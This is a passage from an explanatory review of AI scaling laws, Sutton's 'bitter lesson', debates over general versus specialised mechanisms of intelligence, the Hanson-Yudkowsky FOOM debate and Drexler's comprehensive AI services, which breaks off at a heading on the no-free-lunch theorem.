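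Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. Even a perfect model of English cannot know exactly which word a writer will choose next.
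- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited training on limited data.
- A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The exponents a and b determine how quickly each kind of extra loss shrinks.

Hoffmann and colleagues used their results to decide how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training data. An existing model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They then trained Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the data (1.4 trillion tokens). Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, which gives a total of about 5 × 10²³ for Gopher and 6 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, so the two used about the same amount of computation.

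The published constants are E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later refitted the formula and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. Putting the two models into the formula gives these predictions:

| Constants | Model | E | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
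| Published | Gopher | 1.693 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.97 |
| Published | Chinchilla | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Refitted | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Refitted | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

With either set of constants, Chinchilla loses a little from being smaller but gains more from the extra data. The difference looks small: with the published constants, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rises from about 14.0% for Gopher to 14.6% for Chinchilla. Yet Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a large range of tasks, and improved by more than 7% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

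This result overturned the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who had recommended that developers with ten times as much computation make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow equally, each by a factor of about 3.2. Their rule of thumb is about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for minimizing training loss with a fixed amount of training computation. Developers train some smaller models on far more data because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards.

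Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The published constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicted Chinchilla's own design, while the refitted ones imply about 20. The original paper's error margins were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, then noticed that the reported model sizes were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stayed at about 20 under every interpretation.

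The floor, E, is less certain than the ratio. In a further refit of 217 runs, *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) puts E at about 1.91, compared with 1.69 originally and 1.82 in the first correction. The advice on how to allocate computation is therefore fairly robust, but nobody can say with confidence how much room for improvement remains.

The formula also shows how much computation improvement requires. If developers divide computation optimally between model size and data, the loss above the floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−ab/(a+b)), where C is the amount of computation. With the refitted constants, the exponent is about −0.18. Ten times as much computation then removes about a third of the loss above the floor, and halving that loss takes nearly 50 times as much. Such progress is predictable, but it is fast only if spending or efficiency grows very fast.

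### One formula for text, images, video and mathematics

A formula that worked only for text would say little about general intelligence. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, tested whether the same thing happens with other kinds of data. They trained transformers to predict the next element in images, videos, combinations of pictures and captions, and the answers to computer-generated mathematics problems, and compared the results with those for text. In every domain, the loss followed one functional form, a constant plus a power law:

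L(C) = L∞ + (C₀/C)^k

Here L∞ is the floor, C₀ is a fitted constant, and k determines how quickly the rest of the loss falls. The last column below is calculated from k.

| Data | Fitted floor, L∞ | k | Reducible loss removed by 10 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics | 0.14 | 0.17 | 32% |
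| Text | none found | 0.048 | 10% of the whole loss |

The models for images, video and mathematics were essentially identical except for their input length, and all of them improved smoothly with scale. This is good evidence that general methods exist, and it suggests that developers can expect some improvement from extra computation in a new field before they understand the field well.

However, Henighan and colleagues trained a separate network for each kind of data, so the experiment did not show that one network could learn everything. A shared formula also does not mean that the networks learned at the same rate or learned similar things. Even for the same photographs, the exponents differed with resolution. In all domains, the best model size appeared to grow as about the 0.7 power of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues later ran better experiments on text and found a value near 0.5,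 so the domains had agreed partly on a figure that was later revised for text.

### Where scaling laws hold and where they bend

Recent papers differ on how widely the formulas apply. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that the exponents are the same across language models and hardly depend on the details of the data. In its account, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time and to the network's width and depth. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) examines how the mix of pretraining data shifts the exponents in particle physics. Both could be right, since they concern different tasks and measures, but a law that holds across language models may not carry over to a scientific specialty.

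Many apparent failures in small models come from poor tuning. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with as few as 4 million parameters. When they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate), they could not fit a reliable law. With 64 combinations they could, and with 256 the law was accurate. Larger models are much less sensitive to these settings. Lourie and colleagues still warn against extrapolating far from small models, because small errors compound.

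Other deviations may be real. According to *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026), learning curves at finite model sizes systematically bend away from a single power law. A model quickly learns all it can about some domains in its training data, and the domains it learns more slowly then account for most of the total loss. A smooth average curve can therefore hide rapid progress in one subject and slow progress in another.

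The choice of formula also affects how accurate the predictions are. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative to the Chinchilla formula. In one comparison, its error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, though the two did about equally well on the most distant predictions. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) mentions that the power-law form itself might be an artefact of considering too few alternatives when fitting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a local empirical model instead of a universal theorem, which seems the safest reading.

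### How far the history goes

Sutton chose his cases because they were prominent, and all of them suit search or learning unusually well. Chess and Go have exact rules and an undisputed result, so a program can generate as many games as time allows. For speech and vision, there are huge numbers of recordings and photographs to learn from. By contrast, someone who starts a company may wait ten years to find out whether it was a good idea, and can't go back and repeat those years with a different choice.

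The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* describes two studies that go beyond Sutton's examples. One reviewed 20 years of papers from CVPR, a computer-vision conference, and found that they adhered strongly to the lesson's principles. The other compared improvements to actor-critic algorithms, a family of methods for reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). General techniques for stabilising the training of neural networks did significantly better than those designed specifically for reinforcement learning. The second study is the more useful test, because vision was already one of Sutton's examples and a review of papers can show only which methods researchers chose, not how the alternatives would have done with the same money and computing power.

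Sutton describes the lesson as an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70. He said this in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, after the host suggested that the lesson might stop applying once AI systems can do AI research. The host argued that specialised solutions have scaled badly because human experts are scarce, and that if millions of artificial researchers could write them, the supply of expertise would grow with computing power.

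### Does specialised knowledge come back in?

The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered Sutton within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, which contrasted the fashion for learning networks that use massive computing power with attempts to design any specialised structure for computation. The contrast is less sharp in practice, as Sutton's own vision example shows. Sutton says that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance. Convolution means that the network applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so that what it learns about an ear in one corner also works in another. Engineers who use convolution therefore build an assumption about images into the network before training.

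Defenders of general methods can reply that this is one short assumption for all images, whereas older programs needed rules for particular shapes. The assumption may not be essential. Henighan and colleagues gave their transformers images as a row-by-row sequence of colour values, and the predictions still improved smoothly, although only at low resolutions. The researchers did adjust the design, because networks for images and mathematics needed to be much deeper relative to their width than networks for text.

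Developers also use their judgement when they choose training data. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) finds that the relationship between a language model's training loss and its loss on other tasks depends mainly on the pretraining data. Developers who filter out bad web pages or add more computer code are using knowledge of what the model should be able to do. Choosing data is less specialised than writing a grammar or a set of diagnostic rules by hand, because one collection of text can serve thousands of tasks. It becomes more specialised if developers need a new collection for every profession.

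Sutton goes further than many critics. He told Patel that gradient descent, which trains a network through small steps that reduce its error, makes the network solve the problems it has seen but does nothing to make it generalise well to new ones. He thinks networks that generalise well do so because researchers kept adjusting them until they did. If so, some of the success credited to general methods came from human trial and error. The tuning experiments of Lourie and colleagues suggest a partial answer, since they found good settings by random search, which is itself a general method that uses computation.

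Rewards raise a similar problem. In chess, the reward is winning. Sutton suggests that an animal's rewards are pleasure and the avoidance of pain, and perhaps also understanding its surroundings better. Marblestone and colleagues would say that evolution shaped such signals over a long time. A developer who wants an AI system to give good legal advice also has to specify what counts as good advice, and more computing power does not provide that definition.

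These objections show that "general methods and computing power" is an incomplete description of what has worked, though not that the methods are task-specific. The learning procedure is general, but people still choose its data, settings and rewards. The amount of this work that each new task requires could determine how quickly AI spreads.

### From better prediction to skill

Scaling laws predict loss, but users care about how well a model performs tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models. Performance improved smoothly and predictably with the loss on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, showed no trend, rose and fell, jumped suddenly or got worse as the loss improved.

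The 39% is not the share of tasks on which scaling helps, since a model can also improve unpredictably by suddenly learning a task. Some irregularities also depended on the experiment. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one set of models but improved smoothly in another. On a test of yes/no questions, the trend was hidden in one group of models because their losses were too similar. The three authors acknowledge that better measurement might remove some of the difficulties.

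Evidence also links loss closely to ability. As *Small-Scale Experiments* reports, Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities when they reach the same loss, even if their designs differ. Loss can therefore indicate a model's overall capability, although it does not predict which abilities will appear at a lower loss. Henighan and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning (further training on a particular task), image models kept getting better at classifying photographs as they grew larger, even when their prediction loss was levelling off.

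Their mathematics results are less encouraging for the scaling hypothesis, because scale gave the models no separate ability to solve problems harder than any they had trained on. Larger models did better on these harder problems, but the advantage disappeared when they were compared with smaller models that did equally well on the training problems.

### Sutton against the language-model programme

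Many people cite Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* to justify ever larger language models, but Sutton told Patel that he does not think these models are the right foundation. They use massive computation, but they also take in an enormous amount of human knowledge, which is the kind of shortcut his essay warned about. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another instance of the lesson.

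Sutton's deeper objection is that pretraining gives a model nothing to check itself against. The model learns what a person would say in a given situation, rather than learning what happens when it acts, as an agent does. Sutton regards having a goal as the essence of intelligence, and he does not count predicting the next token as a goal because the prediction does not change the world. He also objects that the models do not keep learning during ordinary use, because the world is too large for anyone to teach a system everything beforehand. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues.

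The agent Sutton wants has four parts: a policy for choosing actions, a value function that estimates how well things are going, a perception system that represents the current situation, and a model of what its actions will cause. It can learn from distant rewards by temporal-difference learning, which compares successive estimates:

error = r + V(next) − V(now),

where r is any reward just received and V is the value function. Suppose that a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5, takes a piece and raises the estimate to 0.7. There is no reward until the game ends, so r is 0, but the error is +0.2, and this immediately strengthens the tendency to make such moves. Sutton thinks that progress towards a ten-year business goal can reinforce the intermediate steps in the same way.

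Silver and Sutton (2025) give language models more credit in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, writing that the models have achieved "a sweeping level of generality". But Silver and Sutton predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from experience. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), he has since left Google DeepMind to pursue this idea at a new company, Ineffable Intelligence, with reported initial funding of about a billion dollars.

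Others in this camp, whose case Patel put to Sutton, agree that future systems will do most of their learning from experience, but think pretraining is the best way to begin, because a system that never succeeds receives no reward to learn from. Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. A network that chose tokens at random would produce it about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts. A pretrained model might get it right once in a hundred, which is often enough for reinforcement learning to improve the model. Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of assumptions by computation but has to learn about the physical world by observation.

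Sutton accepts that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but says it has always turned out badly in practice because researchers become attached to the knowledge and neglect methods that scale. His best example is AlphaZero, which surpassed AlphaGo without using human games. But AlphaZero could play any number of games under exact rules, and most jobs have no comparable simulator. The older failures also involved knowledge that experts had written into programs by hand, while language models acquire theirs through a general learning procedure. Past cases are therefore only a limited guide to whether pretraining will become an obstacle.

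His objection about continual learning may also be easier to meet than he suggests. A commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a critical reply to the interview, points out that a whole system can keep learning even if the language model inside it does not, for example by storing notes on each client and consulting them later. Sutton wants the new knowledge to go into the network's weights, but it is unclear how much a system loses by keeping it elsewhere.

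Sutton's case against language models relies heavily on how animals learn, although his argument in *The Bitter Lesson* did not depend on any claim about brains. He says that infants learn by trying things and seeing what happens, that imitation is not one of the basic processes of animal learning, and that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. In reply, Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's work on skills such as hunting seals in the Arctic, which are too complicated for anyone to work out alone and which each generation learns by copying its elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such imitation a small addition to trial-and-error learning.

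## The view that intelligence needs many specialised mechanisms

Many psychologists think that even a squirrel's intelligence depends on many different mechanisms, each suited to a limited range of problems, rather than on a single principle. The economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that AI becomes more capable as people accumulate knowledge and combine many tools, so a single innovation rarely helps with everything at once. He could be right even if the cortex ran one algorithm, because people would still need decades to absorb what others have discovered.

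### The Society of Mind and evolved modules

In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky explained how simple "agents" could produce intelligence together. When a child builds a tower of blocks, for example, an agent called Builder only switches on other agents. One finds a place to start, another adds blocks, and another decides when the tower is high enough. Adding a block in turn requires agents that find a block, pick it up and put it on top, and no agent at any level understands towers. Minsky thought that intelligence gets its power from this diversity of agents, not from one perfect principle.

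The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby reached a similar conclusion from evolution. Our ancestors had to choose food, avoid predators, find mates and deal with cheats, and success means something different in each case. A rule for picking ripe fruit is no help in choosing a partner. Cosmides and Tooby argued that natural selection would therefore have produced many separate mechanisms, or modules. They added that a general learner could never discover some important facts from its own experience. For instance, the children of close relatives are less healthy on average, but nobody sees enough births to work this out before choosing a partner. Over thousands of generations, though, natural selection can favour people who avoid mating with close relatives. Steven Pinker popularised these arguments in *How the Mind Works* (1997).

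Their best-known evidence comes from a puzzle with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". To check the rule, people need to turn over D and 7, but most choose D alone, or D and 3. Suppose instead that the rule is "anyone drinking beer must be over 18", and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old. Most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a mechanism for detecting cheats.

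Critics replied that the puzzles differ in other ways too. The drinking rule is familiar, and it concerns what people ought to do rather than what is true. Even if adults do have a specialised ability to detect cheats, they might have learned it. Reading is only a few thousand years old, too recent for a specialised mechanism to have evolved, yet literate adults have a patch of cortex that responds especially to written words. The argument about close relatives is harder to answer, but it requires only an inherited aversion. That would fit Byrnes's Steering Subsystem or one of Marblestone's built-in cost functions just as well as a separate module for reasoning about family.

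### Building blocks from duplicated parts

Gary Marcus, a psychologist who studied language at MIT, first held a strong version of the modular view. In his MIT talk *Computational diversity and the mesoscale organization of the neocortex* (2014), he recalled that as a graduate student he had expected Broca's area, a region important for language, to have its own custom-designed circuit. He came to accept that it does not. He said that, to a first approximation, areas of the cortex look surprisingly alike, and that one computational model can sometimes do fairly different jobs. He was looking for a theory that could reconcile this with the differences between language and vision.

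In *The atoms of neural computation*, published in *Science*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) propose that the cortex contains a set of distinct building blocks, each of which carries out an elementary computation and takes part in many tasks. Language would use a particular arrangement of these blocks, some of which also serve other abilities, rather than an organ of its own.

Marcus compares the cortex to a type of chip called a field-programmable gate array. The chip is a grid of logic blocks that all look the same. An engineer can set one block to add numbers and its neighbour to process a signal, so the chip can do many different things even though its layout is regular. The six layers of the cortex would correspond to this regular layout. Molecular signals and experience would determine the final connections, which Marcus calls the "last mile" of wiring.

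Marcus thinks the different blocks arose through duplication and divergence, a common process in evolution. His favourite example is colour vision:

1. An ancestral animal has one gene for a light-sensitive molecule that responds best to a certain wavelength.
2. A copying error leaves its descendants with two copies of the gene.
3. One copy keeps doing the original job, so a mutation in the other is less likely to kill the animal.
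4. The second copy gradually changes until its molecule responds best to a different wavelength.
5. The animal can now compare the two responses and tell colours apart, which it could not do with one type of molecule however sensitive it was.

A cortical circuit could have multiplied and changed in the same way. Marcus compares the resulting areas to an arm and a wing, which share a plan but differ in kind as well as in size. This would help explain why people have language and chimpanzees do not, although their genomes are very similar. He doubts that brain size is the whole explanation, because babies have small brains and still learn to talk. Gene duplication has been important in the human prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead involved in planning, but Marcus acknowledges that nobody knows exactly what the duplicated genes do there.

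He described the proposal as a framework rather than a specific theory, but it makes some predictions. Complete maps of the connections between neurons should reveal fundamental differences between areas that look alike under an ordinary microscope. Molecular signals as well as experience should produce those differences, and they should have large effects on what each area computes. The proposal would be hard to defend if experimenters could connect any kind of input to any part of the cortex and have it work.

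### The table of ten computations

Marcus and colleagues also published a table of ten computations that the blocks might perform, with possible mechanisms and places in the brain. They call it a preliminary guess. These three entries give an idea of its range:

- Gain control keeps signals within a usable range. A circuit can do this by divisive normalisation, in which it divides each neuron's input by the total input to the group. In a simple version, r = x/(s + total), where x is one neuron's input, r is its response and s is a constant. Suppose that s is 1 and two neurons receive inputs of 10 and 30. Their responses are 0.24 and 0.73. If the light becomes ten times brighter and the inputs rise to 100 and 300, the responses are 0.25 and 0.75, so the pattern hardly changes.
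- Working memory holds information for a short time, such as a phone number that someone is about to dial. Neurons that excite one another can keep firing after the number has disappeared from view. The table places this in the prefrontal cortex.
- Variable binding ties a value to a placeholder, as when x stands for 7 in algebra. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, so a listener has to represent which noun fills which role.

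The table lists gain control and information routing as common to many areas of the cortex. Those entries would fit a uniform cortex quite well. The case for different blocks depends more on entries such as working memory and variable binding, which the table assigns to particular regions.

Marcus and colleagues describe several ways in which neurons might bind variables. In one, activity in a part of the prefrontal cortex works like an address, determining which other part the basal ganglia store in or read from, whatever that part contains. In another, each variable has its own physical location, and a pattern that spans many regions represents a symbol, so that "black" is the same symbol in "black cat" and "black sedan". In a third, neurons for "subject" and "dog" fire together, while those for "object" and "man" fire together at a different moment.

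Another possibility is to represent both roles and words as lists of numbers, or vectors, and multiply them. A simplified version uses four numbers and multiplies them in pairs:

subject = (1, −1, −1, 1)
dog = (1, 1, −1, −1)
subject ⊗ dog = (1, −1, 1, −1)

Multiplying the result by "subject" again gives (1, 1, −1, −1), which is "dog". The same connections would work for "cat" or for a word the listener learned yesterday, because the operation does not depend on which word it receives. Marcus and colleagues say it is unclear whether the brain has the precise connections this scheme requires. They infer from people's ability to use algebra and grammar that the brain must bind variables, but nobody has identified the circuit that does it.

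### Byrnes's answer

Byrnes went through all ten entries and argued that one cortical algorithm could produce or replace them. In his sketch, the cortex builds a huge number of small predictive models. Each predicts, with some degree of confidence, that certain other models or sensory signals will be active. Compatible models can combine, as "purple" and "jar" do in "purple jar", while models that contradict each other compete.

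He then looks for each computation in this scheme. Working memory could be models that fade slowly after use. Gain control would be part of the common algorithm wherever it runs. Decisions would come from competition between models, together with reward signals from the basal ganglia. Areas might still differ in cell densities or initial connections, but Byrnes compares most such differences to the settings of one program.

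Byrnes's example for variable binding is the sentence "You jump". A model for "you" predicts a noun, and a model for "jump" predicts a verb. A third model predicts that a noun followed by a verb makes a sentence with the noun as its subject, so the three fit together. This works for a sentence with one noun, but "the dog bit the man" would activate the same models for words and parts of speech as "the man bit the dog". Something else has to record which noun did the biting, which is the problem the table entry describes. Byrnes said he had not thought about this case in any depth. He has since warned that he wrote the reply early in his study of neuroscience and that it contains mistakes, though he still holds the main idea.

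Part of the disagreement comes from combining two hypotheses, a shared circuit and a shared learning rule, which Marcus told his audience he would mostly treat as one. Ten different computations would refute the shared circuit hypothesis but not the shared learning rule hypothesis, since one rule can produce many computations. To challenge the latter, Marcus needs a computation that people perform but general learning cannot acquire.

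### The identity function

Marcus's candidate is the identity function, f(x) = x, which returns whatever it receives. He trained simple neural networks to copy binary numbers but showed them only even ones, which end in 0. The networks copied the even numbers correctly but failed on odd ones. Adding hidden layers did not help.

This happens because backpropagation corrects each weight attached to an input in proportion to that input. The last input digit is always 0 in training, so the corrections to its weights are always 0 and the network learns nothing about how to use that digit. The output unit for the last digit learns to give 0 every time. Given 1111 (15), the network will therefore tend to answer 1110 (14). Learning to copy the other digits does not help, because each output unit has its own weights.

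If every training example is a four-digit number ending in 0, the rule "copy the first three digits and then write 0" fits as well as "copy the whole number". People prefer the second rule, and infants apparently do too. Marcus and others found that seven-month-olds could extend this kind of pattern to new items, and later work reported the same of newborns. A conventional computer program can also copy any number, because it stores the input in a variable and returns it without examining the digits. Marcus concluded that the mind needs operations on variables and that ordinary neural networks do not acquire them. He pointed out that a 2013 network that solved a similar problem had variables built into it, along with operations for storing and copying their values.

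The result still holds for the networks Marcus described. Current language models, however, easily copy numbers and made-up words, including odd numbers after a few even examples. This is not a clean repetition of his experiment, because their pretraining data included many odd numbers and many examples of copying. Better evidence comes from "induction heads", small circuits that transformers develop during training, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2022. An induction head can find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it, even in a random sequence. General training had produced an operation that works on almost any content, which is much of what Marcus said was missing.

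The design of the transformer makes this easier. Attention can fetch an item from one position and pass it to another regardless of what the item is, and the network applies the same weights at every position. Marcus and colleagues noted an early sign of this in 2014, when they reported that the Neural Turing Machine, a network with a memory it could search by content or location, seemed to learn procedures that required variable binding. The evidence therefore gives some support to both sides. Engineers had to provide a mechanism for moving information around, but the same mechanism now serves language, images and computer code, and nobody had to design a separate block for each entry in the table.

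Marcus's broader assessment has held up poorly. He and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that deep learning had made little progress in reasoning and understanding language, but language models have since made a great deal. The mathematics results of Henighan and colleagues suggest that some of his concern about new cases remains justified. In 2025 Marcus argued that AI systems that write and run code had become hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs, an approach he had long recommended.

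### Hanson's case for accumulated content

Marcus and Byrnes ask what a brain contains, while Hanson gives more weight to what a society has accumulated. From 2008 he debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of AI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges. Yudkowsky expected that one AI system might improve itself so quickly, within weeks or even hours, that it would leave the rest of the world far behind. He called this "FOOM". Hanson also expected AI to speed up growth, but across an economy of companies and systems that trade with one another.

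Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about how many insights AI needed. According to the retrospective *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky estimated about ten, of which perhaps one or two were really important. Hanson thought that a few insights are broad and a great many are narrow, and that most tools become effective only after thousands of small improvements by the people who build and use them. He gave architecture, his term for the design of the mind as a whole, little credit for recent successes in AI.

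Yudkowsky and Hanson both used human evolution as a test case. Yudkowsky argued that people outcompete chimpanzees because of a better mental architecture. Hanson replied that this was a one-time gain, which mattered mainly because it let people accumulate culture. He imagined a group of humans with improved brains living alone in a forest, and predicted that ordinary people would still outcompete them by drawing on everything society has built up since humans acquired language. If he is right, even a very general learning algorithm would begin with an enormous disadvantage.

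### What AlphaGo Zero showed

In October 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used no human games and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued that this favoured his side of the debate. The program got better when its developers discarded the Go knowledge people had accumulated over centuries. Its design had also become simpler, with one neural network instead of two and no hand-made features. A single laboratory had done this without buying specialised components from a large market. Computer Go had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to far beyond human level in about two years, without any AI system improving itself.

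Yudkowsky acknowledged that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can generate its own experience. But he thought AlphaGo Zero's result should have looked different if AI progress were slow and specific to each field, as Hanson expected.

Hanson answered that his claim concerned abilities across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular things. Sorting programs put lists in order faster than anyone can, and linear regression finds trends in data that nobody could see by eye. AlphaGo Zero added one more. Hanson had never said that the set of tools was complete, and he doubted that this was the last one needed or close to it. In his experience with software, most problems require complicated combinations of simple tools, and managing the complexity is the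 hard part.

Probability theory makes it clearer where they differed. One result changes the odds between two theories according to how likely each theory made it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if Yudkowsky is right ÷ chance of the result if Hanson is right)

Suppose someone considers Yudkowsky's and Hanson's views equally likely, and thinks AlphaGo Zero's result had an 80% chance under Yudkowsky's view. If it had only a 10% chance under Hanson's, the probability that Yudkowsky is right rises from 50% to 89%. If it had a 70% chance under Hanson's, the probability rises only to 53%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate the dispute, since both men agreed on what AlphaGo Zero had done and disagreed about how surprising Hanson should have found it.

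Hanson's reading is fair for a program that could only play Go. It also makes his view hard to test, since any successful method can count as one more tool. In the discussion after his reply, a participant proposed two observations that would favour Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform, or a long period in which AI systems became more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson said that the best evidence about whether broad abilities need complexity is the complexity of systems that have them, such as the human brain. His forecast for AI therefore depends partly on the argument about the cortex.

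Language models soon provided a more relevant case because GPT-3, unlike AlphaGo Zero, was a single trained network that could attempt many different tasks. In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of GPT-2 and GPT-3. A simple, standard transformer with a lot of computing power had beaten many specialised programs without further training for each task.

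Yudkowsky later drew the comparison with the brain himself, saying that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. He remembered using this argument in the original debate, but *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that a search of the text did not find it. The argument rules out a mind with one module for every profession, but few people believe in one. Another participant in the 2017 discussion compared the modular view to a toolbox, which contains a hammer and a saw but no wardrobe-builder. Minsky's agents and Marcus's building blocks would be tools of this kind.

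### How the predictions turned out

Writing after the release of GPT-4, the author of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scored the predictions that the two men had made between 2008 and 2013:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a database of facts that people enter by hand, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of human brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
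| Will AI systems easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Will improvements to one AI system help others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Does accumulated human knowledge matter much? | Not with the right architecture | Yes | Unclear |

The author concludes that Hanson probably did a little better. Readers disputed some of the scores. One doubted that two language models can usefully exchange what they have learned. Another thought Yudkowsky was clearly ahead in expecting very general designs and an early arrival of AI, and Hanson was clearly ahead on computing power and large investment.

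Some of Hanson's correct predictions fit poorly with the idea that AI needs many specialised mechanisms. He expected AI designs to converge and improvements to spread from one system to another, and they did. But the improvements spread because so many systems use the same method. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, text and images, which someone who believed in a few general methods would also have predicted.

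Hanson's emphasis on content has held up better, since developers train language models on a significant fraction of everything people have written. According to the retrospective, Google's report on PaLM 2 credits 18 people for work on data, more than for work on architecture. Hanson had praised Cyc, whose staff wrote down facts one at a time, and expected the content to be gathered that way. Instead, a general learning procedure extracted it from ordinary text. Accumulated knowledge can therefore be essential even if AI researchers do not have to build a separate mechanism for each part of it.

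Hanson's view implies that AI will improve steadily through many small gains, not through a single innovation that suddenly transforms every field. An MIT study partly fits this. According to HyperAI's *AI may overtake human workers sooner than thought* (2026), Matthias Mertens, Neil Thompson and their colleagues examined thousands of tasks from across the US economy and found that AI's abilities were rising quickly but smoothly. However, general methods that improve predictably with computing power would also produce a smooth rise. We would need to know how much separate work went into each task to tell the two explanations apart.

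### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that specialised systems could bring fast progress. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and image recognition. One of these services is developing new ones. A customer with an unfamiliar problem would not need a single machine that can do everything, because the collection could produce a suitable system. Drexler calls this "comprehensive AI services".

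He mainly argues that the ability to learn differs from the ability to do a job. A system with a perfectly general learning algorithm could learn any particular skill, but would not necessarily have learned it. Learning takes time, data and computing power, and nobody has enough of these to train one system in everything. In AI, unlike in people, the learning can also take place outside the system that does the job. A company can train a translation program in a data centre and then sell a finished version that no longer learns.

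Such a system might still need to know a lot. Drexler thinks a translation system would benefit from deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, but would use this knowledge only to translate. Training it harder to translate would concentrate its abilities on that task and would not generally give it new ones.

Drexler expects the development of AI to speed itself up even if no single system improves itself. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can automate the tasks that make up AI research, and each step makes the next one faster. In 2019 he pointed to programs that already searched for better network designs and training procedures, though he expected people to keep providing the fundamental ideas for some time.

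Language models only partly fit Drexler's account. They are products that run separately from the process that trained them, and companies build many specialised services around them. But the same model can translate a letter, write a program and summarise a court judgment, so developers do not need to create a new system for each task. Drexler's account implies that developers will increasingly replace such models with systems optimised for a single task, which should work better or cost less. If broad training keeps improving performance on narrow tasks more than specialisation does, the general model will remain the better product.

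## The view that no learner is general

Drexler and his critics disagree about whether general or specialised AI systems will do most of the work. Some learning theorists object to the contrast, because they think no learner, human or artificial, is strictly general. Any learner has to go beyond the examples it has seen, but many different rules fit those examples. It therefore needs an inductive bias, assumptions that lead it to prefer some rules to others, and it does well only on problems where those assumptions hold.

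### The no-free-lunch theorem

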